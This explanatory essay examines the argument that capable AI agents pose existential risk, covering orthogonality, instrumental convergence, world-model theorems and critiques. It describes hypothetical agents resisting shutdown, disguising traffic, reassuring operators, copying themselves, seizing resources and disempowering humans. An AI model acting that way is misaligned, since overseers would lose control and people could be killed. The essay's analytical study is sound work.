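# Why AI agents that model and plan over the world could pose an existential risk, and why most goals become lethal under strong optimisation

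## The argument and the terms it uses

Since at least 2008, researchers in AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm, have argued that a sufficiently capable AI agent could destroy humanity while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with humanity. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The researchers fear an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The argument assumes an agent that accurately predicts the effects of its actions, chooses the actions that best serve its goal, and has a goal that gives human lives too little weight or none.

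The argument uses "goal" more broadly than people usually do. The philosopher David Chalmers once asked for a version of the argument with explicit premises and a conclusion. One answer, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), says that a system can have a goal without, for example, human-like volition, a model of itself, a single aim or a fixed aim. Its actions can be text on a screen. It only has to steer towards some outcomes, which a digger wasp does not do when it carries out a reflex regardless of the result. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, by the research group AI Impacts, counts a system as goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more probable than others.

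To choose well, an agent must be able to tell what follows from an action in a given situation, and whatever in the agent does this is its world model. It may be a simulator that engineers wrote by hand, or a pattern of weights in a neural network that nobody designed as a model. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For people, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that nobody has a "drive" to do it, but people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims. Optimisation strength is how far an agent can push the world towards the outcomes its goal ranks highest, and it increases with a better world model or a wider range of actions.

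### How an agent chooses

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in 2008, calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He adds that he does not care whether its engineers used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. One planning cycle of such a system runs as follows. The agent lists the actions open to it. It uses its world model to predict the outcomes of each action and how probable they are. It scores those outcomes by its goal, takes the action with the best score, looks at what happened, and starts again. In symbols, the score of action *a* in situation *s* is

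score(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*, *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability that the world model gives to each outcome, and U, the utility function, is a number for how highly the goal ranks it.

P may include a great deal of information about people, such as where they live, what alarms them, and how much they would suffer if the power failed. This information affects the agent's choice only if it changes U or the agent's chance of reaching outcomes that U ranks highly. An agent can therefore know that a plan will hurt people and give that fact no weight when deciding whether to carry it out.

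Suppose an agent's operators tell it to compute as many digits of pi as possible within a year (Bostrom gives an example of a machine with nearly this goal). The agent considers working on its own server, renting more servers, or breaking into every computer it can reach and using them all. According to its world model, the break-in has an even chance of success; if it fails, the operators switch the agent off before it has computed anything. The figures below are illustrative, in trillions of digits. The last column is for a second agent, whose goal subtracts 20,000 if hospitals, banks and power grids lose their computers.

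| Plan | Predicted outcome | Score if only digits count | Score if harm to people counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use its own server | 1, no harm | 1 | 1 |
| Rent more servers | 100, no harm | 100 | 100 |
| Seize every computer in reach | 50%: 10,000, with severe harm; 50%: 0, no harm | 5,000 | −5,000 |
| Plan the agent takes | | Seize | Rent |

Both agents make the same predictions, including the one about the hospitals, and differ only in their goals. The size of the penalty also matters. If the second goal had subtracted 5,000 instead of 20,000, seizing would have scored 2,500, still far more than renting. With these figures, the agent rents only if the penalty exceeds 9,800, so a goal that gives human welfare a little weight can lead to the same choice as a goal that gives it none.

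The odds of success matter too. If the first agent put its chance of a successful break-in below 1 percent, seizing would score less than 100 and it would rent servers instead. An operator who saw it renting could not tell which of the two goals it had. Bostrom makes this point about the pi machine, which may cooperate for as long as cooperation yields the most digits but would change its behaviour at once if it expected more digits from destroying the human species. Good conduct by a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of how the same agent would behave with more options.

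An agent can choose only plans that it can list. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, argues that algorithms built for one specific optimisation problem are not dangerous in the way Omohundro describes. This is a fair point about existing software such as an ordinary chess program, which models only the 64 squares of the board and chooses only among legal moves, none of which can stop someone from unplugging it. Omohundro's chess robot, which resists shutdown and steals resources, has a model that includes its own hardware and the people around it. The dispute is therefore about whether people will build systems of that broader kind.

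The cycle is also an idealisation, since few real systems compute a score for every option and take the maximum. Omohundro expects capable systems to approach it, and his argument comes from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and fuel without improving its position by its own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent can avoid such losses only by behaving as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, and Omohundro argues that a system able to modify itself would remove its own inconsistencies. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. That seems right, so the theorem describes a limit, and how close a particular system comes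 to it has to be measured.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument takes a short form.

1. People build highly capable AI agents.
2. Those agents model the world accurately, including the people in it.
3. Their final goals are not exactly ours.
4. Most final goals give an agent reason to survive and to acquire resources.
5. An agent that pursues survival and resources hard enough kills or disempowers humans.

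If all five hold, the default result of building such agents is an existential catastrophe. "Default" means that nobody has found and applied a remedy. AI Impacts states this assumption explicitly because people want to use the argument to decide how much effort a remedy deserves.

The list is a way to organise the discussion, not a proof. *An artificially structured argument* offers its premises for that purpose, and acknowledges that the people who expect ruin reached that view by weighing many lines of evidence. AI Impacts calls its own version "suggestive but not watertight" and treats the matter as quantitative: how far the goals differ, how large the advantage in ability is, and how easily an agent can do damage. The probability of the conclusion depends heavily on the probability given to each premise. Someone who gives each premise 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives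 at 33 percent for the conclusion. At 95 percent each the result is 77 percent, and at 50 percent it is 3 percent.

Different premises need different kinds of evidence. Whether people build capable agents is mostly a matter of observing what companies develop and sell, and how their systems perform in tests. *An artificially structured argument* also makes a conceptual argument from scientific research. It argues that frontier research requires constantly choosing which questions to pursue, and that a system that steers its own thinking so strictly will be hard to keep from steering events outside it. AI Impacts replies that a horse with mild goals of its own is plausibly worth more to its owner than one that zealously optimised for something. The agents that businesses find useful may be more like the horse with mild goals.

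The evidence on accurate world models comes from theorems about what a competent agent must in effect know and from experiments on the internals of trained networks.

On the premise about goals, argument can show only that harmful goals are possible. Finding out whether training produces them requires experiments on trained systems and records of what deployed agents have done. AI Impacts points out that people already differ a good deal in their goals, and that an imperfectly trained AI might still fall within that range. A large enough departure from human values would be catastrophic, but nobody has shown that ordinary training errors produce one that large.

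The premise about survival and resources is called instrumental convergence, and it rests on conceptual arguments and theorems. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad observes that leading versions of the argument use this premise twice, first to conclude that agents will seek power and then to conclude that alignment is difficult, because it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve. Thorstad disputes the premise, and if he is right, both conclusions lose their main support.

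*An artificially structured argument* says that ordinary instrumental convergence is not enough for the next step, from gathering resources to killing people. The convergence has to be catastrophic, meaning that a wide variety of goals must favour strategies that kill everyone, given the opportunity. Mathematical results on optimising an imperfect measure too hard (forms of Goodhart's law) bear on this claim, as do incidents in which agents have overridden people's interests on a small scale. No experiment can test the step at full scale, so it will always involve extrapolation. AI Impacts raises two difficulties. The humans who oppose a hostile agent would have AI tools of their own, so the agent should not be compared with unaided humans. Corporations also pursue narrow goals with more than individual ability, so a proponent needs to explain why they have not already ended the world. Expert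 surveys record how many informed people find the argument convincing, but they do not directly test any of its five premises.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". This is the standard answer to the many people whose first reaction to the pi machine is that nothing so clever could want something so stupid. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

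The thesis depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence", which Bostrom uses to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. In the planning cycle, greater intelligence gives an agent a better list of actions and more accurate probabilities P, and an agent with any U can have both.

The main objection, from moral philosophy, is that moral truths may exist, that a sufficiently intelligent agent may discover them, and that fully grasping a moral truth may always motivate an agent to act on it. If so, intelligence would pull final goals towards good ones. Bostrom replies that if David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate action without some desire, the objection fails at its last step. If Hume was wrong, an agent might still have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be superb at planning without ever acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom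 borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Such a man could be an excellent planner even if we call him irrational.

These replies work, but only by limiting the thesis to a claim about what is possible. Bostrom himself says that it does not show how easy it would be to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal. In 2012 he suspected that a machine valuing only the digits of pi would be technically easier to build than one valuing human welfare, but this was before developers trained large language models on enormous quantities of human writing, much of it about right and wrong. Such a model certainly learns what people value. The question that matters is whether that knowledge ends up in its goals or only in its predictions, and the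 orthogonality thesis cannot settle it. The thesis does rule out the hope that making a system smarter will make it kind with no further work. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), a sceptic, accepted that much when he answered a list of premises from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but complained that the rest of the statement was too full of jargon to judge.

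### Origins, and the place of indifference

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, imagined a program that took over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The modern form of the argument dates from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) was still puzzled that some audiences were hostile to the argument, because his nine-year-old nephew had easily understood that a machine can't play chess when it is turned off.

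*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a book chapter published in the same year as Omohundro's paper, argues against picturing AI as a kind of person. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) asks the reader to imagine a map of all possible minds, with all humans inside one tiny circle. He argues that people who reason about other minds by asking what they themselves would do will go wrong. His example is Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, who is supposed to be an artificial intelligence but whose face shows ordinary human disgust when he talks about humanity.

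The argument is that an AI could kill people without malice or disgust, because it has another use for the material they are made of. In the premise that Caplan quotes, Yudkowsky describes a machine that maximises paperclips. It does not hate anyone, but people consist of atoms that could become paperclips, so leaving them alive has an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use for the same material. Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote to his 2012 paper, where he writes that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. Builders who clear a site treat an anthill in much the same way. Showing that an AI has no anger or ambition therefore does not answer the argument. An answer would need evidence that the agent's goal gives enough weight to human lives, or that the agent cannot act on a goal that doesn't.

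Bostrom's paper named the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and distinguished between them, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought them to a wide readership. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, restated the case in *Human Compatible* (2019) using the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Russell attributes the problem to giving machines fixed objectives at all, and proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

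## Why capable agents carry a model of the world, and what it lets them do

Russell's coffee robot has a reason to resist shutdown only if it can predict that it won't fetch coffee without power. The second premise of the argument is that capable agents make predictions like this accurately, including predictions about people. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices contain all the information needed to simulate its environment. This holds however the agent was trained, so it includes "model-free" agents, which learn what to do in each situation and have no part designed as a predictor. Engineers have built many such agents since 1991, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can do without an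 internal picture of it.

### The theorem

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with a probability *P* that never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it with probability at least 0.72. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent keeps to its failure rate on every goal up to depth *n*, though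 their proof uses only a small set of these goals. An observer can then work out an estimate *P̂* of any transition probability from the agent's choices alone, and the error obeys

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If a stiff door opens on one push in five, *P* = 0.2. The table gives the largest possible error for this door at two depths, and for a much rarer event.

| Transition probability *P* | Failure rate δ | Largest error at depth 101 | Largest error at depth 10,001 |
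|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.179 | 0.018 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0047 | 0.0005 |

Making the goals a hundred times deeper makes the error ten times smaller. Depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves very deep goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still, in effect, know the door's behaviour to within 0.018.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent succeeds if it steps left and the door then opens at most *k* times in 50 pushes, or if it steps right and the door then opens more than *k* times. Its first step commits it to one bet, which shows an observer which one the agent treats as better. If *k* is 5, "at most *k*" has about a 5 percent chance, so a competent agent steps right. If *k* is 15, the chance is 97 percent, so it steps left. It switches at *k* = 10, because "at most 9" has a 44 percent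 chance and "at most 10" has 58 percent. Ten openings in 50 pushes gives an estimate of 0.2. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because it can choose the worse bet only when the two chances are within 10 percent of each other. More pushes divide the range from 0 to 1 more finely, so deeper goals reveal the probability more exactly. (Each push takes two sub-goals and the first step takes one, so 50 pushes make a depth of 101.) Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

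The expected utility theorem that Omohundro relied on gives no such assurance, because the beliefs it lets an observer ascribe to an agent may be false. Richens and colleagues point out that one can fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their result concerns the true probabilities and assumes only that the agent is competent, which people can measure.

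They tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of eleven levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and then gave them either-or goals. At depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for the least experienced agents and 0.032 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. The experiment is weaker evidence about model-free agents than it looks, because these agents planned with a model that they had explicitly learned. The method had no access to that model, but the experimenters already knew it was there.

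Agents that care only about the very next state are an exception. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants, but not how likely. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so nobody can tell from an optimal agent's choices whether the probability of reaching that state is 0.01 or 0.99. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that no procedure can recover even a rough model from the choices of such an agent. The exception does not cover the agents in the argument for existential risk, because they plan many steps ahead.

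Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, with a weaker guarantee of accuracy. For the stiff door at depth 101, with δ = 0.1, the permitted error rises from 0.06 to about 0.10. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail more often could toss a coin at every either-or goal and reveal nothing.

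The result for partly hidden environments holds even where all states look the same to the agent, which Cifuentes acknowledges is odd. It holds because the goals in the proof refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve them by wandering at random, provided it picks the better bet at the start. An agent could achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it had. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the probabilities at all where all states look the same. The extension therefore gives less support than its title suggests to claims about agents that see the world through a camera or a text window.

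### From the theorem to the real world

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on any less-than-optimal agent that is deterministic and chooses only by its current state and goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which such an agent does worse than that rate. The figures for depth 10,001 in the table therefore describe an agent that may be very hard to build. The paper also replaces the single requirement on the whole environment with separate requirements on single transitions. If an agent is reliable on goals that depend on a particular transition, its implied estimate of that transition is accurate, and the error bound is tighter than the original one. In one test at depth 100, the new bound was 0.67 percent, against 5.31 percent for the original. Where the agent is unreliable, its model can be completely wrong.

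They demonstrated this in a maze with 625 states. They put a key and a door on transitions that had passed their test, and the agent found both by nearly the best route. The agent wandered and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper on transitions that had failed. (The test requires knowing the true probabilities beforehand, so it suits a laboratory better than the open world.) An AI agent might similarly have an excellent model of software and a poor one of factories, so the second premise of the argument has to hold for whichever parts of the world a dangerous plan would use.

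The theorem's other assumptions matter more for this purpose. It assumes fixed transition probabilities, which is a reasonable approximation for a door, but people change their behaviour once they have seen what an agent does. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent events. In the proof, the agent returns to the door repeatedly, but an agent cannot return after someone has destroyed it, and no sequence of actions reverses human extinction. The theorem therefore does not cover the permanent transitions that the argument is about. An agent would have to infer them from other knowledge, as people infer that they are mortal without having died.

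An agent's model can also leave out rare events. At depth 101, the permitted error for a one-in-a-thousand event is nearly five times the event's probability (last row of the table), so an agent could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still treat the event as impossible. It might fail to anticipate a rare opportunity to escape its operators' control, or a rare inspection that would catch an escape attempt.

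Having a model also doesn't give an agent a goal. In the proof, the observer supplies the goals and the agent pursues them, so the result would apply even to a perfectly obedient agent. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem establishes only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. They do note that an accurate model can be used for any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment. This fits the orthogonality thesis, since an agent could learn about the world through harmless tasks and then use that knowledge for harmful ones. They also see a safety benefit, because people could extract the model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. Other researchers propose building only the predictor, without an agent.

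### What accuracy adds

Suppose the pi-computing agent from the previous section has a model that treats shutdowns as random faults that strike about once a month. The best it can do is save its work often. If its model instead predicts that operators will switch the machine off when they notice unusual network traffic, plans that disguise the traffic score higher than plans that don't, even though the goal hasn't changed. If the model also covers what the operators read and what reassures them, the agent's plans can include sending them a message. If it represents the agent's own program as a file on a particular server, they can include copying that file. Only the probabilities used in planning have improved, but plans can now make use of people, the off switch and the agent itself.

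Accuracy also makes long plans feasible. If a thirty-step plan fails when any step fails, and each step goes as predicted 95 percent of the time, the plan succeeds about 21 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that rises to about 74 percent. Agents that can notice a failure and plan again do better, but they need a good model for that too.

An agent with a kinder goal needs the same knowledge. The agent that rented servers instead of seizing them did so because it predicted that seizing them would harm hospitals. Keeping an agent ignorant of people would make it worse at manipulating them, but also unable to avoid hurting them.

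### Explicit models and their errors

Many engineers in 2026 build the predictor as a separate component and train it on recorded experience. Yann LeCun's proposed architecture for AI also has an explicit world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes models that predict future observations, such as the next frames of a video, from models that compress each observation into a short code and predict how the code will change. An agent can use its model to plan while it acts, or it can practise inside the model and act on the habits it learns there. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), an agent that plans while acting adapts at once when its goal changes, but the model's errors affect its choices again at every step.

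*Back on Track* (2026) describes a typical planner. An existing policy proposes an action, and the planner samples many sequences of actions near that proposal. A learned model predicts where each sequence leads, and the planner picks the one with the best predicted result. It carries out the first few actions and then plans again. The planner searches only near the original proposal because strange actions lead to situations missing from the model's training data, where the model's mistakes can make a bad plan look good.

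Researchers call this problem model exploitation. In the best-known early case, from 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside its own learned simulation, and it found a trick that worked only there. The problem persists in newer systems. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner for a simulated robot arm kept missing the cube it was supposed to pick up, because the world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. More searching could not help, because the search was already finding plans the model rated highly. Retraining the model on the planner's failures helped, and the planner's score rose from 66.6 to 84.8 percent in the worst-affected setting.

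*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) contains a proof that such errors are close to unavoidable. Consider an agent that can vary its behaviour smoothly, by adjusting the probabilities of its actions. Unless its model ranks all possible policies exactly as reality does, or one of the two makes no distinction between policies at all, the model will rate some policy above another that is in fact better. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem. What limits the damage is a short planning horizon, meaning roughly the number of steps ahead that count in the agent's decisions. Let *d* be the largest error in the model's predictions for a single step, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one tolerates misrankings worth up to the maximum reward for one step, the longest horizon with a guarantee is

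*H* = 1 + 1/√*d*.

A model with an error of 0.01 is safe in this sense for 11 steps, and planning 101 steps ahead requires an error of 0.0001.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and results in practice can be better. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that on one simulated task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, the model's predicted returns stayed close to the actual ones over thirty test episodes, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. A plan to take over the world, however, would be long, and its decisive steps might allow only one attempt.

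Errors in an agent's model offer some protection against such plans, but less than they first seem to. A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, so it tends to pick plans that its model overrates. Suppose the pi-computing agent's model predicts a 50% chance of successfully seizing other people's computers, when the true chance is one in a thousand. The agent tries, and its operators almost certainly switch it off. Poor models should therefore lead to more reckless attempts but fewer successes. These failures would warn people, but an agent that retrains on them will also plan its next attempt with a better model, as the robot arm did with its cube.

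### Models inside language-model agents

The planners above work in narrow settings, and a model of a robot arm and a cube doesn't include an operator or an off switch. Language-model agents learn about a much wider range of situations. Their developers train them first to predict the next piece of text and then to carry out tasks. Zhu points out that the text describes events, actions and consequences, so the same training can teach a system what tends to follow an action, which action probably led to a given result, and what someone would do next. Much of that text is about people, so a system that predicts it well will also have learned a good deal about how people behave, including how they supervise machines.

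This knowledge is implicit. With an explicit model, an engineer can run a plan through the predictor to see the outcome, and can replace the goal without changing the predictions. A language model can't be separated this way, because the same weights produce its predictions and its actions. Researchers can look for the knowledge by training a probe, a small program that reads the state of the environment from a network's internal activity. They can then alter that activity and check whether the network's choices change to match. Li and colleagues did both in 2022 with a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. As Richens and colleagues observe, such a probe recovers only the current state, not a model that predicts what will happen next, and it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe.

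Their own method avoids the second difficulty because it uses only an agent's choices, so it would in principle work on a language-model agent whose weights are secret. So far, both they and Lu and colleagues have demonstrated such methods only in environments with at most a few hundred states. The theorem makes it likely that a broadly competent language-model agent has a usable model of the things it is competent at. Researchers have to measure, for each system, how well that model covers the agent's operators, its hardware and the consequences of being switched off.

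## Why most goals give a reason to survive, take resources and displace humans

An agent whose world model covers its operators and its own hardware can work out what would help it reach its final goal. If instrumental convergence holds, many of the same things would help with most final goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, reasoning better, having better technology, and having more resources. He claims only that they raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. All five have exceptions, many of which he supplies.

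### Survival and stable goals

An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, blocking one attempt is not enough, and it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. Its utility function counts only chess wins, so murder carries no negative weight. The robot also has a reason to get tougher hardware, make backups and put copies of itself in distant places.

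Bostrom suggests that an agent that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. Omohundro expects copies to protect themselves anyway, because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. An agent loses this reason to survive when its survival doesn't help achieve its goal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker one may destroy itself so that the stronger can take control.

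An agent has a similar reason to keep its goals. The chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. But an agent can sometimes serve its present goal by changing it. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with one such case, in which an agent may add to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and let its rivals see the change to deter them from attacking. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will make deals with it. Omohundro also expects a defeated military system to accept a change that preserves some of its goals if the alternative is destruction.

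Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the underlying reasoning in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality. They argue that when an agent abandons a goal, it does not by doing so fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

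In one of their examples, slightly simplified, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day and doesn't press it. By the next day she no longer has the goal, and she leaves the wall unfinished. On their view, she was not irrational on either day. The ordinary theory of rationality offers some support for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes dropping an end as one of three ways to escape a conflict between one's ends and intentions. The others are to intend the means or to stop believing that the means is necessary.

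A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall painted and knows that losing the goal will prevent it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and hold that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure occurs. The critic answers that an agent is irrational if it does not take a necessary means to its goal, no matter when the failure occurs, and that keeping the goal is a necessary means.

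The critic seems right about Marian, but what an AI agent would do depends more on how it scores the future than on what "irrational" means. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day and could switch tonight to valuing cakes, then make 1,000 of them tomorrow. If it scores both days by its current goal, keeping the goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10. If it scores each day by whatever goal it will have that day, switching is worth 1,010. The planning cycle at the start of the argument uses a single utility function throughout, so an agent that plans this way keeps its goal. Another commenter notes that an agent using the second rule would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

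Southan also accepts that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and does not predict that AIs will abandon their goals. But the objection does show that stable goals depend on an assumption about how an agent evaluates its future, and that this assumption doesn't follow from rationality alone. An agent still has reasons to acquire resources for as long as it has its goal.

### Reasoning, technology and resources

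A one-time effort to find a better way of thinking benefits an agent for the rest of its existence, so Omohundro expects agents to improve themselves early. He doubts that barriers would stop them. An agent that cannot edit its own code might build another program to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer on top of its code and edit that. Bostrom sees more reasons for an agent not to improve its intelligence. Intelligence takes time and memory to acquire, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much of its own. He cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. He thinks the incentive to improve is strongest for an agent that has an open-ended goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape the whole future.

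Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. But inventing a technology and learning to use it may take more resources than it is worth, and some technology is dangerous to its owner. Bostrom gives the example of a world government that avoids developing anything that would make rebellion easier.

Omohundro's "resource balance principle" helps explain why a goal about chess or digits of pi could come to involve mines and power stations. An agent does best when an extra unit of resources would help equally in every part of its operation. If the agent that computes digits of pi has plenty of processors but little electricity, another power station adds more digits than another processor. It may then run short of copper for the cables. Almost any large project uses energy, matter, space and time.

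Omohundro says that agents will be motivated to take resources from others by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". An agent's choice among these depends on what it would lose by each, so an agent that other people or machines can punish may prefer trade to theft. This is why Omohundro recommends laws and enforcement for AI systems as well as cooperative goals. Enforcement protects people less as the agent becomes stronger than those who enforce the rules.

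An agent with a limited goal may still have a reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking its count indefinitely. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an undetected mistake, and each check removes 99 percent of the remaining risk. The first check raises the chance of success by about one in a hundred, the second by about one in ten thousand, and the third by about one in a million. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. If each check had a downside equal to slightly more than a millionth of the goal's value, the agent would stop after two. Bostrom says the agent continues only if using the extra resources has no relevant downside for it and it has nothing better to do. He adds that acquiring more may also not be worth the effort for agents that can't expand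 easily, or whose rivals have already taken what is available.

### From useful to worth pursuing

Having a billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to distinguish the claim that resources would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent should pursue them, which may be false even when the first is true. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

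Gallow argues that anyone who assumes the downsides of acquiring resources are small for a superintelligence has already assumed something about its desires, because a downside is whatever an agent doesn't want.

Gallow then considers an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two actions in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if only one of them gains resources. When there are more options or several stages, the agent leans towards actions with more certain results, towards preserving its desires, and towards actions that leave it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default. Formal proofs about power that start from different assumptions reach stronger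 conclusions.

The result depends heavily on what "random" means. Gallow assumes that how much the agent likes one possible world reveals nothing about how much it likes any other, so a random desire may rank a world where a million digits of pi have been calculated far below an almost identical world where only ten have. The goals people give machines are much more orderly, since more profit, more solved problems or more cured patients usually counts as better. Extra resources help more regularly with such goals. Gallow's argument therefore works well against reasoning from total ignorance about an AI's goals, but it is weaker against the claim that ambitious commercial goals, in particular, give an agent reasons to acquire resources.

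### Three routes to human deaths

An agent that pursued the five instrumental goals could cause mass deaths in three ways, even though none of these goals is to harm people. Each way requires different things of the agent.

An agent could kill people as a side effect of large-scale industry. If its goal gave too little weight to human deaths, it could build enough factories, mines and data centres to poison the air, flood farmland or overheat the planet.

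The agent could also use human bodies and habitats as material. In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". It could put farmland, rivers and sunlight to other uses too.

The agent could also remove humans because of what they might do. People can cut its power, bomb its data centres, or build another AI. A rival AI might be the greatest threat, because people who have built one highly capable agent know how to build a second, which could compete on equal terms and might want something else. Even an agent with very modest needs, such as the one with 32 paperclips to protect, could have this reason. An agent strong enough to kill everyone might also be able to deal with the threat by confiscating the world's advanced computer chips and watching the factories that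 make them. People would then survive but permanently lose control of their future, which is also an existential catastrophe.

### Matter, energy and heat

Human bodies are a poor source of material. Eight billion people at an average of 50 kilograms weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kg, and the Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kg:

4 × 10¹¹ / 6 × 10²⁴ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

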